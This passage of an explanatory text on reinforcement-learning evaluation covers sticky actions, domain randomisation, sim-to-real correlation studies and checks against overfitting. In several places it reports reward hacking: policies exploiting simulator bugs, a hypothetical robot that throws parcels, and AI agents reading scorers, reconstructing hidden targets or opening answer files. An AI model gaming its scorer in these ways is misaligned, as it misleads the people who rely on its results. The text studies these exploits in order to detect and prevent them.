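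Many researchers had tried to solve the same problem by randomising only the start of the game, for instance by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. The game is still predictable after the start, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect. Random starts also don't stop an agent from triggering bugs that require perfectly timed moves, such as one that Machado and colleagues mention in Q\*bert.

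*Dopamine* (2018), a software package for reinforcement learning, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lower scores in Dopamine, but Rainbow still beats DQN. Adoption was slower elsewhere, and *First return, then explore* (2020), the Go-Explore paper, notes that many recent papers still relied on random waiting. Reporting results both with and without sticky actions is a simple way to show that they do not depend on a predictable environment. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) repeated its main experiments with sticky actions, and its agent still outperformed the human baseline.

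Sticky actions stop only exploits that need precise timing. In some games an agent can earn the most points by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the goal, and such a loop may well still work when a few moves come late. Sticky actions also do not reliably stop an agent from memorising levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that they often failed to do so in generated mazes.

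### Randomised physics

*Domain randomisation* applies the same idea to robots by training policies in many randomly varied versions of a simulator. A policy that depends on one exact value of friction will fail in most versions, so training favours policies that tolerate a range of values.

Muratore and colleagues tested this on two physical machines, one that had to keep a ball at the centre of a tilting plate and one that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator solved both tasks there, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomised physics succeeded in most cases.

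Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, explain mathematically why domain randomisation can work. They assume that the simulator has finitely many versions, all clearly different, that reality is one of them, and that a robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time. The best policy for the randomised simulator then uses its memory of what has happened so far to identify which version it is in, and behaves accordingly. In an episode of *H* steps, it loses at most on the order of (log *H*)³ reward compared with the best possible policy for reality, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

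The weak point is the assumption that reality is among the versions, because the theorem gives no guarantee if every version has the same flaw. In the main model, the versions also share one reward, which the theorem assumes is correct, so throwing is still rewarded however widely the parcel team varies the physics. Randomisation might even favour throwing, if a slippery floor affects a thrown parcel less than it affects a walking robot.

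### A stopping rule for randomised training

Training on too few versions of the simulator leads to the simulation optimisation bias, so Muratore and colleagues developed a rule for deciding when a policy has seen enough of them. Their method, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Draw a number of simulator versions at random and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets of versions. For each set, train a *reference* policy on it, starting from a copy of the candidate.
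3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference policy's own versions, with the same random seeds. Record how much more the reference policy earns.
4. If a reference policy earns less than the candidate on some version, training has gone badly. Replace its result with a better reference policy's, or with zero if there is none.
5. Resample the recorded differences many times to calculate an upper confidence limit on their average.
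6. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of versions and start again.

Unlike the candidate, the reference policies have trained on the versions of the environment used in the comparison. If they perform only slightly better than the candidate, the candidate probably copes with unfamiliar versions. This method takes a lot of computation, since most of the simulated experience goes into training reference policies that are used only for comparison.

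The trials on real machines support randomisation more than they support the rule, because another method that randomises the physics without such a rule also transferred to the machines in most cases.

The rule can't detect a flaw that the candidate and reference policies share. If the candidate throws parcels, the reference policies will throw them too, because they start as copies of the candidate and train under the same scorer. The differences will be small, so SPOTA will stop with a confidence limit that is correct for the simulator.

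### Tuning the randomisation on real returns

Somebody has to choose the ranges of friction and mass, and engineers usually do so by trial and error. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, proposed to choose them by their results in reality. If φ stands for the ranges, an inner loop trains the best policy θ\*(φ) in simulators drawn from those ranges, and an outer loop looks for

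the φ that maximises *J*_real(θ\*(φ))

where *J*_real is the return in the real environment. In the experiments, a second physics engine, MuJoCo, stood in for reality, while the policies trained in one called Dart. Tuning the ranges improved the return in MuJoCo by an average of 102% for a hopping robot and 80% for a walking one, compared with simple default ranges.

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) did this with physical robots. Its method, BayRn, trains a policy for each of several randomly chosen φ, runs the policies on the robot, and fits a statistical model that predicts the real return from φ. It uses the model to pick the next φ, and stops when a policy's measured return passes a threshold for success. The objective doesn't require the simulator to resemble reality, so BayRn can select unrealistic physics if policies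 trained on it work on the robot.

Testing policies on the real robot addresses the validity gap directly, because a trick that works only in the simulator won't raise a policy's score there. But it also creates a new outer loop in which the robot trials are the holdout, and these trials are always few. Stopping at the first good result favours lucky policies, so a team would need fresh trials of the chosen policy to estimate its true success rate.

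The gain also depends on how the team measures success on the robot. If a finish-line sensor in the real room also counts thrown parcels, the outer loop will still favour throwing.

### Whether simulated scores predict a real robot's

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how well the popular simulator Habitat predicts which navigation policies work best on a real robot. They arranged cardboard boxes into three layouts in a laboratory room, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine policies on the same routes in the room and in the simulator. Each policy attempted five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

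The nine policies had trained in Habitat with different sensors and settings. The researchers scored them by success rate and by path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the robot fails. For each measure, they calculated the correlation across policies between scores in simulation and scores in reality.

The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Looking for the cause, Kadian and colleagues found that the policies had learned to take shortcuts by pushing into obstacles and sliding round them. This exploit worked because a robot that hits a wall in Habitat slides along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot's bump sensors make it stop. Habitat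 also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through a wall, so a path could seem shorter than the shortest possible one.

They then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best version had sliding off and no noise:

| | Original simulator | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.84 |
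| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average efficiency in simulation minus reality | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The last row follows from the published scores of the nine policies. The same scores suggest that training with sliding made the problem worse. The original simulator's scores were too high by an average of 0.16 for the three policies trained with sliding, and by 0.08 for the other six. This is weak evidence, because there were so few policies and their training also differed in other ways.

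The improved correlations are probably a little too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulators using the same nine policies. They are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for the original correlation of success rates and 0.41 to 0.97 for the improved one. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the main change, turning sliding off, had a clear physical reason. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) cited this result and also turned sliding off, so that the agent "cannot cheat".

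The policy that was most efficient on the real robot, at 0.74, also came first in both simulators, so a team that only wanted the best policy would have chosen the right one with either simulator. But in the original simulator it led by only 0.01, ahead of two policies that scored about 0.6 on the real robot. With sliding off, it led by 0.06.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers now often report such correlations for new simulators. *X2Real* (2026) gives a practical reason. Developers of general-purpose robot policies need to compare many configurations, training checkpoints and hyperparameter settings, and they have too few robots to test them all. They are therefore starting to use simulators to score the candidates in an outer loop.

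The reported agreement is often very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces hand-written physics with a neural network that generates what the robot would see after each action. It repeated the trials behind RoboArena, a leaderboard for real robots, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The correlation increased with the number of trials, as expected if chance errors had hidden part of the agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

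Other checks use less data. *PolaRiS* (2025) copied six real environments and ran each policy 20 times per environment, so a single success rate has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on one task, where two policies succeeded in both and a third failed in both.

A correlation that combines results from several tasks can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods badly, if some tasks are easy in both simulation and the real world and others are hard in both. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs, so it also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, this measure takes the largest difference in real-world score between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across policies. A value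 of zero means that the simulator's ranking is perfect.

A correlation is also unaffected by a constant error. If a simulator scored every policy exactly 20 points above its real score, the correlation would still be perfect. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on four tasks, but that the simulated scores were slightly higher.

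### What a high correlation can hide

Most importantly, a correlation describes only the policies that the researchers tested. The policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* had learned by imitating real demonstrations and had no chance to find flaws in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues' policies had trained for 500 million steps in Habitat, which may partly explain why their first correlations were so much lower.

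Suppose the parcel team tests eight honest policies whose simulated scores rise in steps of 5 points from 47% to 82% (policy B). Each scores 4 points lower on the real robot, so the correlation between simulated and real scores is exactly 1. The team then adds policy A, which throws, and which scores 84% in simulation and 54% in reality. The correlation falls to 0.76, which many people would still consider good, and the mean maximum rank violation rises from zero to about 10 points. But an outer loop would choose policy A, which has the highest simulated score and ranks only sixth of the nine in reality.

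When measuring the correlation, a team should therefore include some policies that the search selected, and should repeat the measurement after a long search. The highest-scoring policies are the most informative because the search will choose among them.

### Checks that an ordinary project can add

A *second physics engine* is much cheaper than a robot. Engines make different approximations, so a policy that relies on one engine's errors will often fail in another. The gains Vuong and colleagues made by tuning for MuJoCo suggest that these differences are large enough to matter. Testing in a second engine would probably have exposed the bug behind the cheetah's extreme speeds, but not shown that cartwheeling was unwanted, because the reward for forward speed would have been the same in both engines.

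*Keeping the scorer out of reach* means running it as a separate program, so that neither the policy nor an AI agent writing code can read or alter it. This would have stopped the cloud-computing scheduler from reading future availability in the simulator's memory. But an agent can still learn about a hidden scorer from its feedback. Shao and colleagues cite the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, who found agents reconstructing hidden targets this way. Hiding the scorer also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if it is wrong.

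*Watching the best runs* catches exploits that nobody thought to test for. Throws might account for 24 of policy A's 84 successes per 100 episodes. Someone who watched ten random episodes would then have a 94% chance of seeing a throw. If the policy threw in only 2% of episodes, the chance would be 18%. A reviewer should therefore watch more episodes of the final candidate than of the others, including some that score unusually well. People rating simulated robots have found strange movements that scored highly, though two raters may disagree about what looks natural.

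For AI agents, the equivalent of a video is the log of commands. For each suspicious event, Shao and colleagues check whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. They call a score misleading only if all three are true. An agent may open a file of answers and then ignore it, or copy the answers and get no points. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it had added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

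A final test should not inform any earlier decision. Machado and colleagues recommend a second, independent evaluation of an agent's best policy, which removes the maximisation bias. The final test will correct for exploits too, but only if it measures the outcome differently from the score that guided the search.

*Publishing the number of configurations tried* helps readers judge how much of a result might be luck. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues complain in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* that many published results come from the best settings found by ad hoc tuning on a few environments. The number is easy to report when software runs the search and logs every trial. It does not reveal an exploit, but it is needed to estimate *p*(*n*).

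### Which check addresses which gap

The parcel team can now assign a purpose to each check before the search begins. The table shows what each would reveal about policy A:

| Check | Gap it addresses | Result for policy A | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 fresh simulated episodes | Sampling gap | Score falls from 92% to 84% | All exploits |
| Four rooms kept out of tuning | Overfitting to the other eight rooms | Throwing still works | Flaws that all the rooms share |
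| Second physics engine | Validity gap from the physics | Some throws may bounce back over the line | Flaws in the scoring rule |
| Scorer in a separate program | Validity gap from reading or altering the score | No change, since the policy doesn't tamper | Flaws in the scoring rule |
| Video of ten random episodes | Validity gap from unintended behaviour | Throws are visible | Rare or subtle exploits |
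| 50 deliveries by the physical robot | Whole difference between score and performance | About 54% arrive on the robot's back | Problems in rooms unlike the test room |

Watching the video is the easiest check that would expose policy A, and once the team has seen a throw, it can correct the scorer. The robot test takes the most work. Kadian and colleagues needed about six minutes a run, and at that rate 50 deliveries take five hours. But the robot test is the only check that would reveal the slippery floor.

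### How a check becomes a target

Suppose the team accepts a policy if at least 34 of the 50 real deliveries succeed. A policy with a true success rate of 54% has about a 3% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 78% has about a 97% chance. The test separates them well if the team uses it once. But if the team tests 30 revised policies, each with a true rate of 54%, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%. Using the robot test repeatedly in this way makes it part of the outer loop, and its score then has a sampling gap of its own.

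Testing policies in a second physics engine takes fewer resources but is a less direct check, and repeated tuning against it causes a worse problem than policies passing by luck. Suppose half of the policies are honest, and that honest policies pass the test 90% of the time while exploits pass 20% of the time. Then 82% of the policies that pass are honest. Every time a policy fails, the team changes the reward and tries again. Some of these changes produce exploits whose throws work in both engines, so the share of exploits that pass gradually rises. If it reaches 80%, only 53% of the policies that pass are honest, and the check is almost worthless. Running more episodes in the second engine would not help, because these throws do succeed there.

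The team should therefore record how often it uses each check and treat the frequently used checks as part of the search. It can use the second engine and the four spare rooms freely during development, as long as it keeps another test for the end. If a policy fails the final robot test and the team redesigns it, testing it on 50 new deliveries will remove the effect of luck, because the test measures the outcome the team wants. A policy can more easily pass a video review by accident if the reviewer looks only for throws, so the next reviewer should be someone who has not seen the earlier failures and does not know what the team changed.
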